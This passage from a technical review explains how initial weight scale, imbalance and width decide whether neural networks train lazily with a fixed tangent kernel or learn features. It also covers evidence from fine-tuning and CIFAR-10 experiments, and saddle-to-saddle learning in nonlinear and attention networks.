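They call such weights λ-balanced. The number λ plays the part of δ, and it too stays constant under gradient flow. The solution assumes white inputs and a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers, but the weights need not point along the modes of the data. Dominé and colleagues stack W₁ᵀ on top of W₂ to form a matrix Q. The product QQᵀ then contains W₁ᵀW₁, W₂W₂ᵀ and the end-to-end map, which together determine the kernel and the predictions. It obeys

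d(QQᵀ)/dt = F QQᵀ + QQᵀF − (QQᵀ)²,

where F is a constant matrix built from C_yx and λ. This is a matrix Riccati equation, a relative of the logistic equation, and it has an explicit solution for every λ.

If the modes start decoupled, each follows the scalar equation with δ = λ. As λ approaches zero, the learning curves become the sigmoids of Saxe and colleagues. As |λ| grows, every mode approaches the curve 1 − e^{−|λ|t}, whatever its strength, so the network no longer learns strong modes faster than weak ones.

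The solution also gives the final representations. For a mode of strength s, the squared singular value is ½(√(λ² + 4s²) − λ) in W₁ and ½(√(λ² + 4s²) + λ) in W₂. With λ = 0, both equal s, so both layers reflect the structure of the task. With λ = 10, the three earlier modes of strength 4, 1 and 0.25 have values of 11.4, 10.1 and 10.0 in W₂, which is close to a multiple of the identity, and 1.40, 0.10 and 0.006 in W₁. The large layer, W₂, dominates the kernel and hardly changes, but the small layer has learned the task's structure, with larger ratios between the modes than between their strengths.

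Dominé and colleagues call this the semi-structured lazy regime. Training with large random weights in both layers, by contrast, leaves no visible task structure in either. A linear network can therefore learn features that are useful later even when its kernel stays nearly constant. In one of their experiments, networks first learned a tree-structured set of items and properties, then learned a new property for one item while most of their weights stayed fixed. Networks with zero or positive λ extended the property to related items, and did so better as λ increased. Networks with negative λ, whose first layer had stayed close to the identity, did not extend it.

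Imbalance also helps a network unlearn. Suppose the scalar network has learned u = −1 and the target changes to 1. If δ = 0, the kernel 2|u| vanishes as u approaches zero, and the network gets stuck at the saddle. If δ = 10, the kernel never falls below 10, so u passes through zero without slowing down. Dominé and colleagues prove the corresponding result for matrices. When the relationship between inputs and targets is reversed, networks with nonzero λ can learn the new relationship, but balanced networks in theory cannot.

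### Which layer is larger

The scalar kernel contains δ², so only the size of the imbalance matters. When inputs have several coordinates, its sign can matter too. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, study the simplest case, a network with one hidden unit and output a(w·x), where w is a vector. With equal learning rates, δ = a² − ‖w‖² stays constant, and the kernel is

K(x, x′) = a² x·x′ + (w·x)(w·x′).

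When a is large and w is small, the first term dominates. Kunin and colleagues call this an upstream initialization because the earlier layer learns faster. The first term treats all input directions equally and barely changes, so the network can fit any linear target lazily. In a downstream initialization, w is large and a is small, so the second term dominates and the network can respond quickly only to the part of the target that lies along w.

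For example, let δ = −10, let the target vector have length 1, and let w start at 60 degrees to it. With white inputs, training quickly adjusts a to fit the part of the target along w, which leaves 75 percent of the loss. Reducing the rest requires w to turn, and Kunin and colleagues' equation for a large imbalance gives a turning rate proportional to 1/|δ|. The loss falls to 10 percent of its initial value at about time 16, compared with about time 0.1 when δ = +10. The downstream network (δ = −10) is lazy at first and enters a rich phase later, and a larger imbalance lengthens the delay.

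Networks with more outputs behave similarly, but the effect of λ depends on their shape. Dominé and colleagues calculate that networks narrowing from input to output become lazy for large positive λ and have a delayed rich phase for large negative λ. For networks that widen, the signs are reversed. The delay occurs because the large layer initially gives the kernel too few directions to represent the solution.

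In linear networks, a large imbalance either prevents or delays feature learning. Kunin and colleagues find that it can instead promote feature learning in networks with ReLU units. A ReLU unit responds only to inputs on one side of a boundary perpendicular to its weight vector w, and the kernel depends on which units respond to which inputs. In an upstream network, w is short and receives strong gradients, so it turns quickly. A vector of length 0.01 needs to move only about 0.01 to turn by a large angle, so the kernel can change greatly while the weights move very little. In a downstream network, w is long and hardly turns, so the same units keep responding to the same inputs, and training is lazy if there are enough units to fit the data.

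Kunin and colleagues tested this by training wide ReLU networks to imitate a narrow one on inputs with 100 coordinates. Networks with small upstream weights had the lowest test error. In another experiment, they trained a one-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, a task on which networks often memorize the training examples long before they generalize. Shrinking the initial embedding weights, which make up less than 6 percent of all parameters, considerably shortened this delay. The theory covers only ReLU-like networks with one hidden layer, and its conservation laws hold for gradient flow but not for the noisy, finite steps of ordinary training.

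### Output scale can replace width

Jacot and colleagues obtained a constant kernel by making the hidden layers infinitely wide. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed that scaling up the output of a network of any fixed width can have the same effect. They multiplied the outputs h(θ) of an arbitrary smooth model by a factor α and divided the squared-error loss by α² to keep the training speed comparable. The larger α is, the less the weights need to move to change the outputs αh by a given amount. If the initial output is zero, then over any fixed training time the weights move by an amount of order 1/α, and the distance between their path and that of the linearized model is only of order 1/α².

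In the scalar network, multiplying the output ab by α = 10 gives the same result as multiplying each weight by √10, so starting at a = 1 and b = 0 with α = 10 is equivalent to the case δ = 10 in the table. Chizat and colleagues note that this works for any model whose output scales as a power of its weights, so large initial weights can also produce lazy training, provided that the initial output stays bounded.

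They also give a rough test that can be applied before training. For the squared error, a model is lazy if

‖h(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(θ₀)‖ / ‖Dh(θ₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1, where Dh and D²h are the first and second derivatives of the outputs. The ratio compares how far the outputs must go with how far they can go before the Jacobian changes. In the scalar network it is simply |s − u₀| divided by the initial kernel, which is 0.1 for δ = 10 and about 500 for the balanced start. The condition on the initial output matters. If a = b = 10 and the target is 1, the weights are large, but the output must fall from 100 to 1, and the kernel falls from 200 to 2. A second hidden unit with weights 10 and −10 would cancel the first unit's output. The kernel would then start at 400 and change by only about 0.005.

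Chizat and colleagues illustrated the difference by training ReLU networks to imitate a network with three hidden units. In a two-input network, the hidden units moved to the directions of those three units when the initial weights were small. They hardly moved when the initial weights were large, although the training loss still fell almost to zero. In a second experiment with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and 1,000 examples, the test error rose with the scale of the initial weights until it matched the linearized model's error.

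Lazy training does not always last. Chizat and colleagues' bound for a general loss covers only a fixed training time, and *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) finds that diagonal linear networks started from large weights pass through a lazy phase and then a rich one. The transition time grows with the logarithm of the initial scale.

### Many hidden units and many modes

The scalar formula extends to any number of hidden units. Let the output be (a₁b₁ + ⋯ + a_m b_m)x, again with input 1. Gradient flow makes each sum aᵢ + bᵢ grow, and each difference aᵢ − bᵢ shrink, by a common factor. So the product κ² = Σ(aᵢ + bᵢ)² · Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² stays constant, and

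K = √(κ² + 4u²).

*Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network* (Xu and Ziyin, 2024) solves this model exactly for any width and any initial weights. In its solution, the squared learning speed is the sum of two terms. The first depends on the target and drives feature learning, and the second depends on the initial weights and drives kernel learning. At the end of training, these are 4s² and κ² in the formula above.

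If the weights are independent random numbers with variance σ², κ is close to 2mσ² for large m. The network is therefore lazy when mσ² is much larger than s and rich when mσ² is much smaller than s. Widening the network and raising the variance of its weights have the same effect on the kernel.

Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024), in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, prove an approximate version for whole matrices, which holds with high probability for wide two-layer networks with random Gaussian weights. For a mode aligned with the data, it reduces to

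du/dt = 2√(u² + m²σ⁴)(s − u).

Each singular value of the end-to-end map is lazy while it is below mσ² and behaves like a balanced mode once it is above. Suppose mσ² = 0.5 and the modes have strengths 4, 1 and 0.25, all starting at zero. They are half learned at times 0.33, 0.60 and 0.68. In a fully lazy network with the same initial kernel, all three would be half learned at 0.69. The weakest mode trains almost exactly as it would with a fixed kernel, while the strongest crosses the threshold early and speeds up.

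The regime affects how well a network can recover a low-rank matrix from noisy observations. A lazy network learns the signal and the noise at the same rate, so no stopping time recovers the matrix accurately. In the active regime, the signal's large singular values cross the threshold and converge before the network fits the noise. In a simulation by Tu and colleagues with a rank-5 matrix, the test error was lowest in the short period after the five largest singular values had converged. For a d-by-d matrix in their setting, the boundary between the regimes is where mσ² grows in proportion to d.

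### Infinitely wide networks can learn features

The relationship between width, initial scale and learning rate also explains why infinite width doesn't force a network to be lazy. If the scalar network has m hidden units with weights of variance 1, and its output is divided by √m as in Jacot and colleagues' scaling, its kernel is 2√(1 + u²/m), where u is now the scaled output. With 10,000 units, the kernel rises from 2 to 2.0001 as u goes from 0 to 1. If the output is instead divided by m and the learning rate is multiplied by m, the kernel, including the learning rate, becomes 2√(1 + u²). It then rises from 2 to 2.83 over the same range of u at every large width, including in the limit.

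This second choice is the mean-field scaling. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) explains the difference for a nonlinear network with one hidden layer of n units. A training step changes each hidden unit by an amount proportional to the learning rate times the unit's output weight. Under the NTK scaling, this change is of order 1/√n and vanishes as n goes to infinity. Under the mean-field scaling, the output weight is of order 1/n, but the learning rate is of order n, so the change is of order one.

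Yang and Hu then classify all scalings in which the initial weights, the layer multipliers and the learning rate are powers of the width, excluding those under which the network's values blow up or its output never changes. For tanh and a smooth version of ReLU, every remaining scaling either changes the last hidden layer's features or trains the outputs with a fixed kernel, but never both. This result holds for a number of training steps that doesn't grow with the width, and it requires the nonlinearity. Yang and Hu point out that a linear network with one hidden layer changes its features while its kernel stays fixed when only the first layer trains, much like the semi-structured lazy networks of Dominé and colleagues.

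Under the usual initialization, the kernel stays fixed in this limit because the learning rate must shrink as 1/n to keep training stable. Yang and Hu propose the maximal update parametrization, which rescales the layers so that all of them change as much as stability allows. With one hidden layer, it is equivalent to the mean-field scaling. They tested its infinite-width limit on Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. In the NTK limit, the vectors for American cities and states remained essentially random, but Yang and Hu's limit separated the two groups. It also solved word analogies better than finite networks, which approached its performance as they grew wider. Practical networks do learn features under the usual initialization, which *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) attributes to their finite width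 and larger learning steps.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a feature. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) criticizes earlier work for looking only at single hidden units, and shows that a hidden layer as a whole still changes in the lazy regime as its width n goes to infinity. The two findings are compatible because n changes of size 1/√n, one per unit, form a vector of length one. But Yang and Hu's measure, the average product of the activations for two inputs, stays constant in that case, so a new output layer trained on those features gains nothing from the earlier training. In very deep networks, according to *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026), each layer's weights can move by a vanishing amount while the features still change, because small changes accumulate over many layers.

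### The kernel turns before it grows

A kernel can change in size, shape, or both, but only a change in shape affects which directions the network learns. If all kernel values double, the outputs follow the same path twice as fast. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, show that when a linear network has small initial weights and white inputs, its kernel changes shape first and then size. They call this silent alignment because the kernel reaches its final shape before the loss falls appreciably.

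Consider a two-layer network with one output and the target s(β·x), where β is a unit vector. As in the first phase that Martin and colleagues describe, the tiny weights align with the target while the loss hardly changes. This takes a time of order 1/s, after which the kernel is approximately

K(x, x′) = g(t)[x·x′ + (β·x)(β·x′)],

so it is twice as strong along β as in any other direction. With L weight matrices, it is L times as strong. The loss falls only later, as g(t) rises along a sigmoid from a value of order σ² to s, where σ is the initial scale. Since the shape is fixed by then, the trained network computes nearly the same function as kernel regression with its final kernel. The network has learned features and is still a kernel method, but with a kernel that it took from the data.

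With several outputs, silent alignment requires the weakest mode to align before the network learns the strongest. A mode of strength s takes a time of order 1/s to align, so with modes of strength 4 and 0.25, the weaker mode needs about 4 units of time. From a starting strength of 0.001, the network has half learned the stronger mode by time 1.04. Delaying that until well after time 4 would require a starting strength far below one millionth. When mode strengths vary this much, the kernel keeps changing shape as each mode appears.

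Unwhitened inputs also interfere, because the first layer initially aligns with C_xxβ and has to turn toward β later, while the loss is falling. Atanasov and colleagues tested this effect in ReLU networks. On 1,000 whitened images of the digits 0 and 1, the kernel had aligned with the labels by about time 50, and the loss began to fall around 300. Regression with the final kernel reproduced the network's predictions well, while regression with the initial kernel did not. On CIFAR-10 images that were less thoroughly whitened, alignment continued while the loss fell, and the final kernel predicted the network's outputs less accurately, though still much better than the initial one.

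### Where the low-dimensional subspace comes from

A linear network with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output has 785,000 weights. Its Jacobian rows depend linearly on the input, so for any given weights they span at most 784 dimensions, however many examples there are. In the lazy regime, the weights' displacement from their initial values stays close to the subspace these rows span at the start of training, whatever the targets.

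In the rich regime, the network with small initial weights and white inputs aligns with β and then moves close to a two-dimensional region, with one dimension for the size of each layer's contribution. The random initial weights still determine which combination of hidden units the network uses, but the targets determine the input direction. The network approaches this region during the plateau, while the loss barely changes.

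A rich path can have more dimensions than a lazy one. With white inputs and a very large imbalance λ in a square network, all modes are learned at the same rate, so the weight change is a fixed vector multiplied by 1 − e^{−|λ|t}. The path is then nearly a straight line, however many modes the data have. A balanced network with small initial weights turns in a new direction each time it learns another mode, so its path through three well-separated modes needs three dimensions. Because the number of dimensions doesn't identify the regime, a better test is to change only the targets, with the same inputs and initial weights, and check whether the kernel's leading directions also change.

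## How well a fixed kernel predicts practical networks

Width, initial scale and learning rate determine whether a network's kernel stays fixed, and practical networks fall between the extremes. Researchers have compared the accuracy of kernel regression and trained networks, and have measured how the kernel changes during training. Measuring the kernel gives more direct evidence, because two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

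### The case for a fixed kernel

Jacot and colleagues' theorem holds for a limited training time and requires the layers to become infinitely wide one after another. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, removed both restrictions. They train a ReLU network with hidden layers of equal, finite width to convergence by gradient flow on the squared error. If the network is wide enough, its prediction on any given test input of length 1 differs from that of kernel regression by at most ε, with high probability. They multiply the network's output by a small constant because it must start close to zero. The required width grows polynomially with the number of examples, the depth, 1/ε and the inverse of the kernel's smallest eigenvalue.

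Li and colleagues' review of kernel theory describes a result by Lai and others that holds for all inputs and all training times at once in networks with one hidden layer. The network's test error then approaches that of kernel regression too, so statisticians' results on how fast kernel regression learns from data also apply to very wide networks.

Practical networks are much narrower than these theorems require, but their kernels might stay fixed for another reason. By Chizat and colleagues' test, training is lazy when the outputs need to change only a little. This could be true of fine-tuning, in which a network already trained on a large general data set is trained further on a small one for a particular task. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, examined this for RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters.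 Encouragingly, earlier work had found that NTKs do well on data sets of a few hundred examples, and that regression with the kernel of a pretrained image network comes within six percentage points of fine-tuning on several tasks.

Malladi and colleagues turned each task into filling in a blank, which RoBERTa had learned to do in pretraining. For a film review, for example, they appended "It was" and a blank, then compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". They proved that if a pretrained network's errors on such a task vanish as its width grows, fine-tuning approaches training with a fixed kernel. They tested 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, drawing five random training sets for each.

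On 12 of the 14 tasks, regression with the pretrained network's kernel consistently reached at least 90 percent of the fine-tuned accuracy. With 16 film reviews per class, it scored 88.3 percent, compared with 89.0 for fine-tuning. It did badly at sorting questions by type, scoring 56.0 percent to fine-tuning's 80.3, perhaps because the prompt for that task was only a colon. The kernel also fell further behind when the researchers added a new output layer instead of using a prompt, trailing by up to 16 points on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3.

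High accuracy doesn't show that fine-tuning followed the kernel, so Malladi and colleagues also checked whether the linearized network achieved at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the average change in the kernel's entries, relative to their initial size, was below 2.0. Eight tasks passed consistently. The second threshold is generous, since a kernel whose entries all doubled would pass, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose the thresholds by hand. The extra checks mattered for sorting news articles by topic, where kernel regression did well but fine-tuning with Adam did not behave linearly. They attribute this to Adam's larger learning rate.

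Later work extends the theory, but the evidence remains mixed. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable during fine-tuning of sufficiently wide pretrained networks, including ones with transformer decoders. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) accept that fine-tuning is not always linear and try to make it so by adding a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the pretrained weights. They also prove a bound on the gap between the network and its linearization.

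In their experiment on film reviews with RoBERTa-base, a penalty of λ = 10 reduced the distance the weights moved from 2.52 to 0.34 and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. But the gap between the network's outputs and those of its linearization fell much less, from 2.79 to 2.30, and with penalties between 0.1 and 2 it was larger than with no penalty. Small weight changes are therefore weak evidence of a fixed kernel, as Kunin and colleagues' results with ReLU networks had already suggested.

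This weakens the support for a more recent application. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) assume a fixed kernel when fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, because its weights moved by less than 0.011 on average. They use the kernel to choose which token positions (words or parts of words) send gradients back through the network. In models that read from left to right, using only the last 100 to 500 positions matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning in nearly all their tests. The kernel was a useful guide, but this result doesn't show that it stayed fixed, and Kowsher and Chen don't claim that their analysis describes fine-tuning exactly.

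They also measured the kernel for a single token position in three language models of very different sizes. The sum of its eigenvalues was only 1.5 to 5.2 times the largest one. If such a kernel stayed fixed, fine-tuning through that position would at first change the outputs in only a few directions.

### Infinitely wide networks on CIFAR-10

Training from random weights is a harder test, because the outputs must change much more. Arora and colleagues developed an efficient way to compute the exact NTK of an infinitely wide convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Some of their networks also use global average pooling, which averages each filter's responses over the whole image before the output layer. They compared the kernels with finite networks of 1,024 channels per layer on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. To keep the comparison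 fair, they used squared error for both and trained the finite networks without data augmentation, batch normalization or weight decay. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Layers | Network without pooling | Kernel without pooling | Network with pooling | Kernel with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
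| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

The best kernel reached 77.4 percent accuracy, about ten points above the previous record for a kernel chosen without using the training data. The kernels were more accurate than the shallowest networks but less accurate than the deepest ones. Without pooling, going from 3 to 21 layers raised the finite network's accuracy by almost 16 points but did not improve the kernel's. Arora and colleagues concluded that theories based on a fixed kernel probably can't fully explain the success of neural networks.

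Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, looked for the source of the gap between fixed kernels and practical networks. To stay close to the theory, they first trained finite networks on CIFAR-10 with a small learning rate and no weight decay. They then added common training practices one at a time. The results depended heavily on the architecture.

For fully connected networks with three layers of 2,048 units, the kernel reached 58.3 percent accuracy, against 46.2 for the finite network. Averaging the outputs of 64 networks with different random weights raised their accuracy to about 58 percent, so most of the shortfall came from random variation between networks. For eight-layer convolutional networks without pooling, the kernel was also more accurate at first, at 66.8 percent against 60.7, but weight decay, a larger learning rate and early stopping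 together raised the finite network to 77.5 percent. With pooling, the finite network was more accurate even without these changes, at 80.6 percent against 77.0. A form of image whitening raised the kernel to 83.2 percent, within two points of the network.

Weight decay and large learning rates both cause networks, even wide ones, to depart from the kernel's predictions. Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, whereas the corresponding penalty in kernel regression pulls them toward their initial values. Above a critical learning rate, the linearized network diverges, but the real network can move to a region of lower curvature and keep learning.

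Lee and colleagues also tested the kernel of an infinitely wide network in which only the output layer trains. On CIFAR-10, it was about as accurate as the NTK, with 58.6 percent accuracy for fully connected networks, 66.7 for convolutional networks without pooling and 78.0 with pooling. So when the kernel is fixed, training the hidden layers as well brings no clear benefit here. The NTK therefore probably does not capture what practical networks gain from training their hidden layers.

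### Measuring the kernel during training

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how far the kernel of ResNet20 moves when the network trains on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They treat each kernel matrix K as a long list of numbers and define the distance between two kernels as one minus the cosine of the angle between the lists:

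1 − tr(K₁K₂ᵀ) / √(tr(K₁K₁ᵀ) tr(K₂K₂ᵀ)).

Doubling every entry leaves this distance at zero, so it detects changes in the kernel's shape but not in its overall size.

The kernel changed rapidly during the first few epochs, or passes through the training data, and then kept changing more slowly. Fort and colleagues saw the same pattern with a constant learning rate, so the usual drop in learning rate late in training does not by itself explain the slowdown. They found similar results for a wider residual network and a simple convolutional network.

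Fort and colleagues made two copies of a partly trained network and continued training them on different random batches. If they split the copies in the first epoch or two, the final networks were separated by a barrier, meaning that the error rose along the straight line between their weights. The barrier disappeared if they split the copies after two or three epochs, which is also when the kernel's change slowed. Small random differences can therefore send training toward quite different solutions during the period when the kernel changes fastest.

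Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the later phase more closely in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*. They trained ResNet-20 and two other image networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and recorded the kernel over 10,000 steps. From about step 2,000 on, the distance between the kernels at two different steps stayed below the same ceiling, however far apart the steps were. The distance from a fixed reference kernel, taken at step 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000, also leveled off.

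Zhou and colleagues' observations fit a kernel that keeps changing but stays within a narrow range of angles, which they call the cone effect. A fixed kernel would give a distance of zero, and a kernel that drifted steadily in one direction would give a growing distance. The kernel may still move in many directions, because a narrow cone can have many dimensions. They also report one exception, in which the kernel kept changing throughout training with no clear division into phases, and they do not yet know what causes the difference.

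*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracks the kernel of a vision transformer on ten training points for 800 epochs. This kernel also changed early, mostly in the first 50 epochs, and plots of it looked the same from epoch 219 onward. Slow movement like that in Zhou and colleagues' experiments would be easy to miss with only ten points and a comparison by eye.

### A target that a fixed kernel learns slowly

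Accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on many design choices, so it's useful to have an example in which a fixed kernel provably needs more data. Let the inputs x have d coordinates, squared length d and uniformly random directions. The target is

y = (β·x)² − 1,

where β is an unknown unit vector. The target depends on only one input direction, and its average is zero.

Kernel regression that starts from an output of zero always learns a function of the form Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), however long it trains. With n training examples, this function lies in the n-dimensional space spanned by the functions K(·, xᵢ). The inputs determine this space, so the labels affect only the coefficients αᵢ.

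The possible targets, one for each β, span a much larger space. It contains every function xᵀAx, with A symmetric, whose average is zero. A has d(d+1)/2 free entries, and the condition on the average removes one, so the dimension is N = d(d+1)/2 − 1. If β is equally likely to point in any direction, the targets spread their variance evenly over N perpendicular directions in this space. Any n functions chosen in advance can then capture at most a share n/N of the variance, averaged over β. As a share of the variance, the average test error is at least

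1 − n/N.

With d = 1,000, N is 500,499, so reducing the average error to 10 percent requires at least 450,000 examples. The argument works for any kernel that does not depend on the labels. For a kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs, such as the NTK of a fully connected network on these inputs, every β is equally hard to learn, so the bound holds for each β when the error is averaged over training sets.

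Now take a network whose hidden units compute a(w·x)², with tiny initial weights. While its output is close to zero, gradient flow on half the mean squared error gives

dw/dt = 2aMw, where M = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ.

Averaged over random inputs, M is 2ββᵀ plus corrections of order 1/d. The part of w along β therefore grows exponentially in units with positive a, while the other parts hardly change. The same mechanism drives the first phase of training in a deep linear network, where the input-output correlation plays the role of M. Once w points along β, the network only has to adjust an output weight and a constant.

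With finite data, the angle between β and the strongest direction of M shrinks roughly as √(d/n). The number of examples needed for a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to d, apart from logarithmic factors, whereas for the fixed kernel it grows at least as fast as d². If the first layer trains only in this early phase and the output weight and constant are fitted afterward, about 50d examples are enough for an error of roughly 10 percent when d is large. For d = 1,000, that is 50,000 examples, compared with at least 450,000 for the kernel. For d = 10,000, it is 500,000, compared with at least 45 million.

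How much adapting the features helps depends on the target. It helps much less for the linear target β·x, which a fixed kernel can learn from a number of examples proportional to d. A fixed kernel needs on the order of d³ examples to learn a purely cubic function of β·x, but M averages to zero for this target, so the early phase described here no longer reveals β.

### Kernels taken partway through training

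The lower bound does not apply to a kernel that depends on the labels. In the example, the hidden units point along β after the early phase, so the kernel favors functions of β·x. Regression with this new kernel needs far fewer examples. A defender of the kernel view can therefore argue that training is still kernel regression, but with the kernel taken after the early phase instead of at the start.

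Fort and colleagues trained ResNet20 normally for some number of epochs, replaced it with its linearization at that point, and continued training the linearized model. Switching after only three or four epochs cut the error to a third or less of what they got by linearizing at the start. Switching between epochs 30 and 90 of 200 essentially matched normal training, so a kernel taken partway through training can be good enough for the rest of it.

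They also tested whether large learning steps explain why linearized training does worse when the switch comes early. They continued training the real network with a very small learning rate and compared it with the linearized one. The real network still did better if the switch came in the first few epochs, but not if it came later. So the kernel's change matters early in training even when the steps are small. Later, a fixed kernel describes slow training well, but ordinary training, with its larger steps, still does better than linearized training for some time.

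Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found that the kernel's later movement is useful too. Test accuracy generally rose the longer they waited before switching to linearized training, especially after step 2,000, when the kernel was already confined to its narrow cone. This largely fits the earlier result, since step 2,000 is one fifth of the way through their training, and Fort and colleagues needed between 15 and 45 percent of training before a fixed kernel caught up. Both experiments show that a kernel can look nearly settled and still not be good enough to replace the network.

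The reply preserves kernel regression as a description of later training, but it gives up much of the original theory's appeal. In Jacot and colleagues' theory, one can compute the kernel from the architecture and the inputs, and so predict before training what the network will learn first. A kernel from epoch 30 is available only after 30 epochs of ordinary training, and the fixed-kernel theory does not predict what it will be. Deep linear networks that undergo silent alignment are an exception, because theory does give the shape of their final kernel.

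The concession also limits how far a fixed kernel can explain low-dimensional paths. If the kernel barely changes after the switch, the rest of the path stays near the span of the Jacobian rows at that point. But the nonlinear training before the switch has already turned the leading Jacobian directions toward the labels, as Oymak and colleagues found. A fixed kernel can explain why the network then learns mainly along those directions, but not how they came to align with the labels.

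The same is true of fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues compute their kernel after long pretraining, during which the kernel was free to change. Their results support treating the kernel as fixed during the short fine-tuning stage on many tasks, but they don't explain how pretraining produced a kernel that suits those tasks so well.

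## Whether learning in stages survives nonlinearity, attention and other optimizers

The theory of deep linear networks suggests how a network's features could come to match the labels, which a fixed kernel cannot explain. But these networks compute only linear functions, so the theory helps explain practical networks only if nonlinear networks also move from saddle to saddle when trained with the optimizers people use.

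Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, make the most general case that nonlinear networks do this. They describe one layer of many kinds of network by a single formula:

f(x) = g_out( Σᵢ φ(g_in(x); uᵢ) vᵢ )

Unit i has incoming weights uᵢ and outgoing weights vᵢ, φ is its response, and g_in and g_out are the layers before and after it. A unit is a hidden neuron in a fully connected network, a kernel (a small filter) in a convolutional network, and an attention head in an attention layer. A solution is simple if it needs few units, which means low rank in a linear network, few kinks (bends in the function) in a ReLU network, few kernels in a convolutional network, and few heads in an attention layer.

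### Wide networks that behave like narrow ones

Zhang and colleagues prove that certain patterns in the weights persist under gradient flow. If two units have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. A unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero, provided its output is then zero for every input. In a ReLU network, if one unit's weights equal another's multiplied by a positive constant, that constant doesn't change. In a linear network, any linear dependence among the units' weights persists. Each pattern defines an invariant manifold, on which the network can compute only what a network with fewer units could. The narrow networks that Jacot and colleagues found inside wide linear ones are examples.

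These manifolds can keep the training path low-dimensional. A ReLU network with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and one output has 785,000 weights. While the weights of all its neurons stay in fixed proportion to one another, the path lies in a subspace of at most 785 dimensions. If the neurons form two groups, with fixed proportions only within each group, the limit is 1,570.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that every point where a narrow network's gradient is zero has a counterpart in any wider network of the same kind, which can be constructed, for instance, by adding a unit with zero weights. As in linear networks, if the best one-unit solution doesn't fit the data, it is usually a saddle for the wider network. Training can then follow the pattern that Jacot and colleagues proposed for linear networks, with effective units in place of rank. The network stays near that saddle for a while,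 escapes to a manifold with two effective units, and continues adding effective units in this way until it fits the data.

### Plateaus from the data and plateaus from the initial weights

The theorems show that such paths exist, but not that training follows them. Zhang and colleagues therefore analyze how two-layer networks with small initial weights leave a saddle, and find two mechanisms.

In a linear network, the stages separate because the data's modes differ in strength. Near the origin, the weights of all units grow as e^{sₖt} along mode k, where sₖ is the strength of that mode. When the strongest mode reaches a size of order one, the part of the weights along mode k is about ε^{1−sₖ/s₁}, where ε is the initial scale. With ε = 0.001 and a second mode half as strong as the first, the part along the second mode is about 0.03, so the weights are nearly rank one. If the second mode is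 90 percent as strong, that part is about 0.5, and the network learns the two modes almost together.

If a unit's response is quadratic in its incoming weights, small differences between units' initial weights separate the stages of learning. A unit's growth then resembles dv/dt = v², whose solution 1/(1/v(0) − t) grows without bound as t approaches 1/v(0). Suppose two units start at 0.010 and 0.008. When the larger one reaches 1, at time 99, the other has only reached 0.038, so the ratio between them has grown from 1.25 to 26. The larger unit can then reduce the error while the other is still negligible.

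Zhang and colleagues tested the difference on linear networks and on linear self-attention, which is attention without the usual softmax. Each head's response in linear self-attention is quadratic in its incoming weights.

| Change | Plateaus in a linear network | Plateaus in linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | Hardly change | Shorten |
| Mode strengths closer together | Shorten | Shorten |
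| All modes equally strong | Only the initial one remains | Shorten but remain |

Adding heads shortens the plateaus because the largest of many random initial values tend to lie closer together. In the 2026 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues add that stages caused by the data produce low-rank weights, while those caused by the initial weights produce sparse ones, with a few active units and the rest near zero.

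Training can also start away from a saddle. When Zhang and colleagues gave a linear network large low-rank initial weights plus a small perturbation, the loss first dropped exponentially and then showed plateaus. When the initial weights already had the rank that the task required, the loss fell exponentially with no plateau. The network still learned low-rank features in that case, so an exponential loss curve does not prove that training is lazy.

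The same analysis explains why some networks should not learn from saddle to saddle. A tanh network with tiny weights is almost linear, so its weights first become nearly rank one. But tanh(2z) does not equal 2 tanh(z), so neurons with proportional weights do not stay proportional as they grow, and the network need not approach the best one-unit solution. Zhang and colleagues expect that tanh networks generally do not learn this way, although the tanh network in Saxe and colleagues' 2013 experiment closely followed the formula for linear networks. In a simulation, a network with the nonlinearity z·tanh(z), which is quadratic near zero, did learn in stages.

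### One attention head at a time

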